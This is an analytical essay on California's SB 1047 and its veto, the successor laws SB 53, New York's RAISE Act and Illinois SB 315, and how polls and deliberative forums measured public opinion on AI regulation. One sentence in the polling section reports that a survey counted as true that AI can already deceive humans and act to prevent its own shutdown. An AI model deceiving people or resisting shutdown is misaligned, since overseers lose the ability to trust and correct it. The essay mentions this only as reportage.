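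Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol describing how the company would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

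From 2026, an outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had complied. A senior officer would sign a yearly statement, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to California's Attorney General. The developer would also publish its safety protocol and the audit report, but could black out passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or other confidential information.

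The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the threshold, those maximums would be at least $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied only if a violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Courts could also order a company to stop a violation. The state could therefore act before a disaster, although Consumer Watchdog said the August changes left it able to act only afterward.

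The whistleblower protection was unusually broad. It covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and employees could report a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law. The Attorney General could then publish the complaint, with sensitive details removed.

### Who would have judged the risk

The bill named the harms but gave no figure for how likely they had to be before the risk was unreasonable. For example, tests might show that a new model can guide a trained biologist through part of the work of making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards block most such requests but not all. Someone would then have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

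Under SB 1047, the developer would decide first, using a protocol it had written. An auditor would check whether the developer had met its duties. If the Attorney General sued, a court would consider how good the protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. That comparison would tie the legal standard partly to existing industry practice.

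The Government Operations Agency would issue guidance on unreasonable risk and could change the computing threshold every year, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. The bill reserved seats on the board for a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and two academics who specialised in AI. The Senate Rules Committee could appoint anyone to the other two seats. In setting the threshold, the agency would have to consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, but not workers or consumers.

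But the same bill also set up a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and required that group to include labour organisations as well as people such as ethicists and consumer advocates. So the legislature was willing to give affected groups a seat when the subject was access to computers, but not when it was how much risk of mass death Californians should accept.

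Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* quotes Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action as saying that laws like SB 1047 would "ensure the public can decide how critical technology benefits society". Her description fits the legislature's role better than the board's, because elected representatives would have decided that AI companies owe the public a duty of care and which catastrophes it covers. Specialists would have decided most of the rest, which nearly reverses the division of labour Chauncey Starr described.

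It would be unfair to make too much of this, because no legislature can write safety tests for models that don't exist yet, and Habermas accepts routine decisions as long as citizens can reopen them. SB 1047 would have given them some ways to do so. Journalists could have read the redacted protocols and audits, and employees could have reported dangers. Board members were meant to be free from outside influence, but the elected officials who appointed them could have dismissed them at any time, so the board would have been much less independent than a central bank. Still, outsiders could learn little from a redacted protocol if the company had removed the passages they needed to judge it.

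### The vote and the veto

On 23 August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies sent legislators a last appeal. *Floor Alert* (2024) called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and asked for national rules instead, noting that many Chamber members had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Wiener cited the same commitments in support of the bill, which he presented as turning the companies' promises into law.

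The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill* reported a count of 41–9 that afternoon, and Wiener's office announced 49–15. The counts differ because members can add or change votes after the roll call. The Senate approved the amended bill 30–9 the next day. Senate votes against it had risen from one in May to nine, even though the bill had become weaker.

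Support and opposition did not closely follow party lines. Wiener is a Democrat, but Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* listed members of the state's congressional delegation as critics and former OpenAI and Google researchers as supporters. OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter quoted by Techyes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than a hundred people from the film industry and a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre urged Newsom to sign it. Both sides cited polls.

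The argument over SB 1047 meets de Wilde and colleagues' conditions for politicisation, since it drew in more people and divided them. It is considerable evidence against the claim that safety advocates kept AI out of public dispute.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he told the Senate that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so a law aimed only at the largest could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and would apply strict rules even to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said safety protocols must be adopted.

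The point about small models supports adding rules for them more than it supports having none for large ones. The point about settings makes sense for a hiring tool, where the harm depends on who uses it and for what. It fits a general model less well, because anyone might use the model to plan a cyberattack and the developer can't know the setting in advance.

In his veto message, Newsom treated the dispute as mostly a shortage of evidence. He began by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against holding back innovation. He wrote that any solution had to be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he praised efforts "led by experts" and "rooted in science and fact". But better measurement cannot settle how large a chance of disaster Californians should accept for the sake of faster progress. In Habermas's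 sense, Newsom turned a practical question into a technical one, and he did so while rejecting a bill that AI safety groups had sponsored. Still, he was an elected official who gave public reasons, and voters could hold the decision against him.

### Three objections and the answers they got

Some of the strongest opposition came from people who work on open-source AI. Open-source developers let anyone download and change their models, so they can't switch off the copies. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the shutdown rule and the liability for other people's uses would discourage companies from releasing models this way. The Assembly committee responded by limiting the shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control, and told open-source users that their models would contain no hidden kill switch.

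This dealt with shutdown, but it only narrowed the problem of liability. A company still had to take reasonable care that copies modified by other people would not enable critical harm, unless the modification was large enough to make someone else the developer. In June, the committee's staff doubted that a company could do this. They noted OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, a tiny fraction of the amount that would have shifted responsibility. The bill let the agency lower this threshold later, but until it did, a company with an open model would have had to predict what other people might do with it.

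Start-ups also worried that only rich companies could afford to comply. Wiener replied that the $100 million threshold left nearly all start-ups with "zero new duties". This seems right about direct duties, but a start-up that builds its product on a larger company's open model would still suffer if that company stopped publishing it. The Chamber of Progress made the related argument that the bill's lighter treatment of models derived from existing ones would entrench the companies that already had large models.

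Fortune (2024) reported in July that some people feared regulatory capture, meaning that the biggest developers would get rules that suited them. OpenAI's opposition counts against the idea that the companies wanted this bill. But one large developer helped rewrite it, and there is no sign that any group of users or workers had as much influence in August.

The third objection was that SB 1047 neglected harms AI was already causing. Brian Chen had predicted that "safety" would bring reporting requirements and leave discrimination and surveillance alone. KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* lists a bill against discrimination by AI systems among those that failed in the same session, which fits his prediction. The failed bill's author was Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had strengthened SB 1047 in June.

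However, nothing suggests that SB 1047 took the other bill's place. The legislature dealt with dozens of AI bills that year, and Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen aimed at "specific, known risks" in the month before the veto. Wiener told the Senate committee that his bill would not address all of AI's risks and harms but was a necessary step. Bauer-Kahan's part in both bills also shows that a politician can care about catastrophe and discrimination at once. The episode does support the milder worry that a legislature may find it easier to agree on preventing mass death than on how employers and landlords may use software.

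### What the fight does for the charge and the reply

SB 1047 has a mixed result on Habermas's tests. It seems to do fairly well on origin, because researchers and campaigners without public office raised the issue, as his "radical professionals" did with nuclear power, and found a senator to carry the bill. They were well connected, and their account of the risks came from specialists, but neither fact makes the bill fail the test.

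As usual, the legislature's committees published the bill's successive versions, the names of supporters and opponents, and long extracts from both sides' letters. Anyone could learn that the Chamber of Commerce objected to the certification rule and how the committee responded. This openness is closer to Habermas's critical publicity than to Adenauer's 1957 pension campaign.

The case is weakest on mutual correction. Legislators did learn from outsiders, and they changed the bill a great deal in response to criticism. But the traceable corrections came from the Chamber of Commerce, open-source developers, the Future of Life Institute and Anthropic, all of whom had the resources to read a technical bill closely. Ordinary Californians appear in the debate as people whose safety was at stake and whose support each side claimed, but it is hard to find a clause that exists because one of them,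 such as a nurse or a teacher, pointed out something the experts had missed.

The supporters of AI safety are therefore right that they forced a public decision about how AI companies behave, but their critics correctly object that the bill, had Newsom signed it, would have left companies and specialists to make most of the judgements about acceptable risk. A defender can reply that developers were already making these judgements alone, and that an auditor, a court and an appointed board would each have taken some of that power from them. So the bill was more democratic than the situation it would have replaced, though by less than its sponsors said.

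The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of the bill's safeguards as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". Mowshowitz was answering people who thought the bill was harsh, but a critic who thought it left too much to the companies could use the same description.

### The working group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, led it with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group took comments on a draft before publishing its final report in June 2025. Even so, Newsom had given a panel of experts a question that two elected chambers had already voted on, and the panel then set the terms for the next bill.

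That bill was SB 53, also by Wiener. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that would carry out the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

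SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law does not define a good assessment or an acceptable level of risk. A company must follow the framework it publishes and issue a report with every new frontier model. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

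The committee listed the changes legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". They had removed independent audits, which an earlier draft required from 2030, and whistleblower protection for contractors. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, and would send summaries to the state in confidence. Anthropic supported the amended bill, but the Chamber of Progress still opposed it and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted more changes.

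SB 53 gives the public more say than SB 1047 would have in two small ways. Ordinary people, as well as companies, can report safety incidents. The legislature also decides whether to update the definition of a frontier model, based on a state department's recommendation, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency and its board change the computing threshold. But SB 53 does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The company decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and the public can read an edited account of how it decided.

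### New York and Illinois

Other states followed with similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for the companies the act covers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation.

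Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers beginning in 2028, restoring the part of SB 1047 that California gave up. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits.

| Law | Who defines acceptable risk | Who checks | What the public sees | State in December 2026 |
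|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Developers, under a duty of reasonable care, with guidance approved by an appointed board; courts in a lawsuit | Outside auditors every year; the Attorney General | Edited safety protocols and audit reports | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Large developers, in their own frameworks | The state reviews incident reports; no compulsory outside audit | Edited frameworks and a report on each new model | In force since 1 January 2026 |
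| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers, in their own frameworks | The state receives incident reports | Safety frameworks | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Large developers, much as in New York | Independent auditors every year from 2028 | Safety frameworks, much as in New York | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

Illinois's audits make it harder for a company to hide that it has broken its own rules, because an auditor can inspect its records. But an auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises without judging whether it promised enough. Auditors are also specialists, so a critic like Chen could see the law as another step towards the "techno-bureaucracy" he feared.

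### How much difference the campaign made

Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), published that day by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, credits the bill with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Later events partly support this claim, though sponsors can be expected to make it after a defeat. Newsom had to explain his veto publicly and accept that the problem was real. He then set up the working group whose report became the basis of SB 53, and when he signed that law he recommended it to other states as a blueprint, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts.

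It is harder to say how much of this the campaign caused. AI models became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, and some states would probably have legislated without it. But SB 53 has the same author as SB 1047, two of the same sponsors and several of the same provisions, so the connection is fairly direct, at least in California.

The effect on what companies do may be smaller. In a press release on SB 53, Wiener's office wrote that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", referring to promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Putting a promise into law matters because a company under pressure from its rivals can quietly drop a voluntary one. But the first frontier AI law in the United States required little of the leading companies that they had not already offered. Developers still decide whether to take the risks, though the public now has a right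 to be told about them.

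## Five polls on SB 1047, and what polls can show

Both sides in the fight over SB 1047 said that Californians agreed with them, and both had polls to support the claim. In five polls taken between July and September 2024, support for the bill ranged from 28% to 78%. The pollsters questioned somewhat different people on different dates, but they differed most in what they told people about the bill before asking for an opinion.

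### What respondents read before they answered

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank that wants the government to act against catastrophic risks from AI, ran three of the five polls, one jointly with a critic of the bill. Its July poll found 59% of Californians in favour and 20% against. The full questions are in Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Respondents read that companies would have to test advanced AI for safety, and would be liable for a catastrophe if they had not taken precautions. Respondents then read arguments from both sides. Supporters warned that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Opponents called this fear-mongering and said the bill would create red tape, push companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers most.

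When AIPI asked again on 4 and 5 August, 65% were in favour and 25% against, according to its *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*.

A few days later the polling firm Bold Decision got nearly the opposite result, 28% for and 46% against, in a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) shows that respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and rated how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Next they read that SB 1047 would create an agency to determine how companies can develop AI models, and that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for not following "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people expected such rules to drive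 away investment and jobs, but nothing about the disasters the bill was supposed to prevent.

In September, YouGov polled registered voters across the United States for Economic Security Project Action, which backed the bill. *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) found 78% in favour and 12% against. Respondents read that companies would have to test their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed that a system could disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. They read no argument against the bill.

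The fifth poll was a joint project of AIPI and Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. They wrote the questions together. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% were in favour of the bill and 25% were against it.

| Poll (2024) | Who answered | Harms mentioned | Costs mentioned | For–against |
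|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Red tape, companies leaving, burden on small and open-source developers | 59–20 |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Apparently as in July | Apparently as in July | 65–25 |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | None | Fines on small start-ups, lost investment and jobs | 28–46 |
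| YouGov, 11–13 September | 1,136 US registered voters | Financial disruption, power cuts, biological weapons | None, except that the Attorney General could hold companies accountable | 78–12 |
| AIPI and Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Power concentrated in fewer companies, harm to open-source AI | 62–25 |

The two August polls make the best comparison. AIPI and Bold Decision questioned Californians less than a week apart, and their figures for support differ by 37 points, far more than the margins of error of about 5 and 3 points. The gap between the September polls is harder to interpret because YouGov surveyed people across the country, and those outside California have little to lose if AI companies leave the state.

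YouGov's and Bold Decision's descriptions of the bill have almost nothing in common, so a person could support it in YouGov's poll and oppose it in Bold Decision's without changing her mind. In The American Prospect, the journalist Garrison Lovely quoted Wiener as saying that Bold Decision had described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Lovely also included the Chamber's reply that the question came directly from language in the bill.

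The Chamber was right that the fines could have reached tens of millions of dollars. The bill also still included the new agency, which Wiener removed only after Bold Decision had finished its interviews. But the bill's $100 million threshold made such a fine very unlikely for the small start-ups in the question.

AIPI's questions were fairer. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely that AIPI had at least tried to present balanced arguments. But AIPI described opponents as accusing the bill's supporters of fear-mongering, which may have made respondents less sympathetic to the opponents.

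### AIPI's two jobs

AIPI openly takes sides. Its press releases on the bill end with a mission statement, which says the AI field "lacks an organization to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that AIPI will fill that role. It plans to use polling to establish itself with lawmakers as an expert on AI safety, and to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

An organisation with both jobs has a reason to ask questions that will produce useful answers, and to present them as favourably as it can. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, called the July result a "decisive public mandate" in its *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. The Future of Life Institute, which had lobbied to strengthen the bill, also released the poll, and its *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) described the 59% as "broad and overwhelming support".

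The rest of the July poll is less decisive. Only 47% of the same respondents wanted their representatives to vote for the bill, 12 points fewer than said they supported it, and the share who weren't sure rose from 22% to 38%. Some people apparently liked the description they had just read but didn't feel they knew enough to tell a legislator what to do. That seems sensible, but a press release claiming a mandate would leave it out.

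In Habermas's terms, AIPI's polls are partly critical and partly manipulative publicity. AIPI published its questions and stated its aims, so anyone could check its work. But in its press releases, AIPI argued for the bill by citing the size of a majority, and a majority can't show whether "reasonable care" is the right legal standard or whether the bill would hurt open-source developers.

The Chamber's poll was closer to the manipulative kind. The Chamber got the result into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the question. Once The American Prospect printed the wording, readers could see how Bold Decision had obtained the result. Disputes like this are a better example of critical publicity than the polls themselves, because people had to defend the questions they had asked.

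### What the poll with an opponent settled

AIPI and Ball ran their joint poll after critics had complained about earlier research on the bill. They told respondents that SB 1047 required safety protocols and audits, set up a state board and let the Attorney General sue. The argument they gave for the bill was the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons. The argument against was that it could concentrate power within the industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition and even for safety research. This objection was more serious than the ones in AIPI's July question, and the new question contained no accusations of fear-mongering.

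The result, 62% to 25%, was close to what AIPI had found on its own. This answers the complaint that AIPI had produced its majorities by writing the questions itself. It also makes the Bold Decision result look like an outlier.

Later in the joint poll, respondents read longer arguments and said which side they agreed with more. 54% sided with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. When respondents read lists of well-known people and groups on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. These figures suggest that some of the 62% supported the bill only weakly, but they don't show that support fell, because AIPI and Ball did not ask again whether people supported the bill.

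Among Democrats, 68% supported the bill in the first question, but only 50% sided with its supporters after seeing the names. Among Republicans, the figures were 53% and 47%. The list of opponents included Nancy Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco, both Democrats, while Elon Musk was among the supporters. Some respondents may have been following people they trusted rather than weighing the arguments. This can be reasonable on a technical subject, but it is also how a question becomes tied to party loyalty, as Critch and Krueger had feared in 2020.

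Habermas's objection to polls still applies to the joint poll. Two specialists, Colson and Ball, decided which arguments mattered, and more than a thousand people each read the resulting poll alone. None of them could ask how likely a biological attack was, or point out a drawback of the bill that both men had missed.

### The poll released with the superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met. It also released a poll of 2,000 American adults by the firm Bryson Gillette, in which 64% thought that "superhuman AI" should never be developed or should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, according to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon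 and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this into 30% who said never and 34% who wanted proof of safety first. Transformer disclosed that the institute funds its publisher.

Another 5% wanted companies to develop the technology as quickly as possible. In a press release, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the 95% includes people who were unsure and the roughly 11% who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, and some of these people might be happy with a race.

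The questions are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read a reasonably neutral summary, in which proponents promised enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. They also read that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Before giving their views on policy, they rated reasons to develop the technology, such as curing diseases, and reasons not to, such as human extinction. This is more information than most polls provide, but the pollsters again chose all of it.

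When respondents rated several policies one at a time, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. So at least 37% supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may have endorsed anything that sounded careful. Separate questions can't show which policy people would choose if they had to pick one.

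A year later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did make people choose among four options for the pace of development. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped. Advocates of a pause can therefore cite a majority when pollsters ask only about a pause, but may lose it when pollsters also offer a slowdown.

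### Whether knowing more makes people more worried

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do. Of those who scored high, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. The Future of Life Institute concluded that people who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards.

The test may partly have measured exposure to the AI safety field's warnings. It counted as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. These are real abilities, but they are also central worries of the field, so anyone who follows it would have scored well and worried more. The finding would be important if it held up, because it would suggest that better-informed citizens move towards the advocates' view.

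Other measures of familiarity gave the opposite result. People who worked in AI, called themselves experts or used AI every day were more open to letting technology companies decide, although they also supported regulation. According to Bryson Gillette, 52% of AI workers supported unrestricted development. This may be because they understand the technology better or because they are defending their jobs.

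When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations first, followed closely by national regulators. Independent scientific organisations came third and AI companies fourth. The Future of Life Institute reasonably took this as support for independent oversight. But the result counts against the claim that such polls show people want to govern AI themselves, because many respondents wanted to take the decision away from companies and give it to other experts.

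### What independent polls agree on

Other pollsters with no stake in a particular bill have also found that Americans are worried about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser of Our World in Data compared five recent surveys that asked about AI in different ways. All five found more negative than positive views, though the size of the gap varied with the wording. In a Pew survey that offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the opposite.

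Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random. He left out online panels that anyone can join, because the people who sign up may be unusual or careless. He cites one such panel in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to a random sample and found 3%. The published reports of the five SB 1047 polls describe online interviews or web panels, and none mentions random recruitment, so their exact percentages deserve less trust than those in Roser's comparison.

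Support for regulation is also broad. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

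In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 adults in late 2025. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 89% agreed AI products should not go on sale until proved safe, even if this slows things down. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, so this figure may be too high. But only 38% agreed that Britain should keep up with other countries even if this meant lighter rules, so respondents weren't agreeing with everything.

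Researchers who were not campaigning over a bill have also surveyed Californians. For the *Carnegie California AI Survey*, Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) polled 1,601 adults in the state in the summer of 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. Respondents thought the government should make companies test their most advanced systems and publish a detailed plan for preventing harm. This supports AIPI's claim that Californians like the general idea behind these laws.

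But the Californians' main worries differed from those behind SB 1047. Privacy was the most common, at 72%, and spam, misinformation and cybersecurity also ranked high. Half expected AI to make the local job market worse, and 69% supported protecting workers from losing their jobs to AI. Nationally, 52% of respondents to the September Quinnipiac University Poll were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. So the public shares safety advocates' wish for rules, though often for different reasons.

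### How many people fear extinction

Estimates of how many Americans fear that AI will destroy humanity vary even more than estimates of support for SB 1047. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. On the same day, Common Dreams ran a headline about fear rather than risk, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters and found that only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

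These results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could be very concerned, see a moderate risk, and still say it isn't likely. An advocate who cites the 73% as the share of people who expect a catastrophe would be wrong, and so would a critic who concludes from the 27% that everyone else is unconcerned.

It is also hard to say how much of this worry comes from AI safety advocacy. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The jump coincided with the first open letters about catastrophic risk, but also with the arrival of ChatGPT, which reached many more people. The share then hardly changed over three more years of campaigning, and was 52% again in 2026.

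Worry about extinction has changed more, but mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. This looks like the beginning of polarisation in de Wilde and colleagues' sense. But in AP-NORC's poll, majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too fast.

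### Agreement that doesn't decide votes

People can agree with a policy when a pollster describes it and never think about it again. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, so Pew avoids technical terms and often lets people answer "not sure". On some questions, about 20% do. When a pollster leaves out that option, the results no longer show how many people are unsure. In YouGov's poll on SB 1047, 10% weren't sure whether they supported the bill, but the question about whether Newsom should sign it offered only two answers, and 80% chose signing while 20% chose rejecting.

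Adding detail to a question can also change the answers. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites an earlier AIPI question in which 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a more detailed version, 72% still wanted to slow it down, but 15% wanted to speed it up.

Polls suggest that few people base their vote on AI. In The Argument's poll, taken around the beginning of June 2026, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. The headline goes too far in saying that they don't care, since a person with an unpaid hospital bill may care about extinction and still name health care and the cost of living. But a politician risks little by ignoring that person's view on AI.

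AIPI recognised this problem in 2024, noting that AI was less salient than other issues because its effects had so far been moderate. Its July poll on SB 1047 asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for a representative who supported the bill. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the results, 38% said more likely, 16% said less likely and 47% said it would make no difference. The 38% is probably too high, because people had just spent several minutes answering questions about the bill.

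The bill's fate fits this picture. In AIPI's August poll, 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16% wanted to remove it. Colson told policymakers to note an "undeniable public mandate" for the version that technology companies had not changed. Wiener removed the division that month anyway, and Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Both seem to have feared the companies' objections more than the voters in these polls.

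Advocates have kept using polls to pressure politicians. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, polled the districts of two members of Congress who wanted to limit state AI laws. It announced the result under the headline *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). A politician can learn from a poll like this that a position could be unpopular if voters started paying attention, and perhaps that someone intends to draw their attention to it.

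That could happen quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, he said, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. In an AP-NORC poll, the largest group, 39%, trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

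### What deliberation adds

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing deliberative polling in the late 1980s to improve on ordinary polls, and ran the first one in Britain in 1994 (Colorado Politics, 2026). Organisers recruit and survey a sample of the public. The participants get balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree, then answer the same survey questions again. The second set of answers is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the subject.

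Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one for Meta on how AI chatbots should behave. According to the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. They considered arguments for and against each proposal and questioned panels of competing experts.

People who had never used a chatbot started the event with different views from those who had. For example, they were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), these gaps generally narrowed because both groups moved towards each other, and some opinions changed substantially. In every country, participants rated the event at least 8 out of 10.

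An ordinary poll would have recorded only the opinions people arrived with. The changes suggest that many of those opinions were provisional, though moving closer together doesn't prove that people learned anything. Some may have softened views that others in their group disliked, and confident speakers may have had more influence, as Fraser would expect.

Deliberative polls also let the organisers choose the subject. Meta's participants could discuss how chatbots should talk to people, but Meta had already decided to build them and didn't have to follow the advice. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has since run a forum on AI agents with industry partners including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. The technology industry rarely consults the public this much, but the companies were still consulting people about their own products.

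A forum in October 2025 dealt with a law instead. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people who did not deliberate, which helps separate the effects of discussion from those of the news. But the law covers algorithms that help make decisions about things such as jobs, health care and housing, not the catastrophic risks that AI safety advocates campaign about.

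A similar forum on SB 1047 would have tested the advocates' claims much better than any of the five polls. Participants could have asked the Chamber of Commerce which small start-ups would pay the fines. They could have asked AIPI how likely a biological attack was, and whether safety tests would prevent one. Some supporters and opponents of the bill might have changed their minds.

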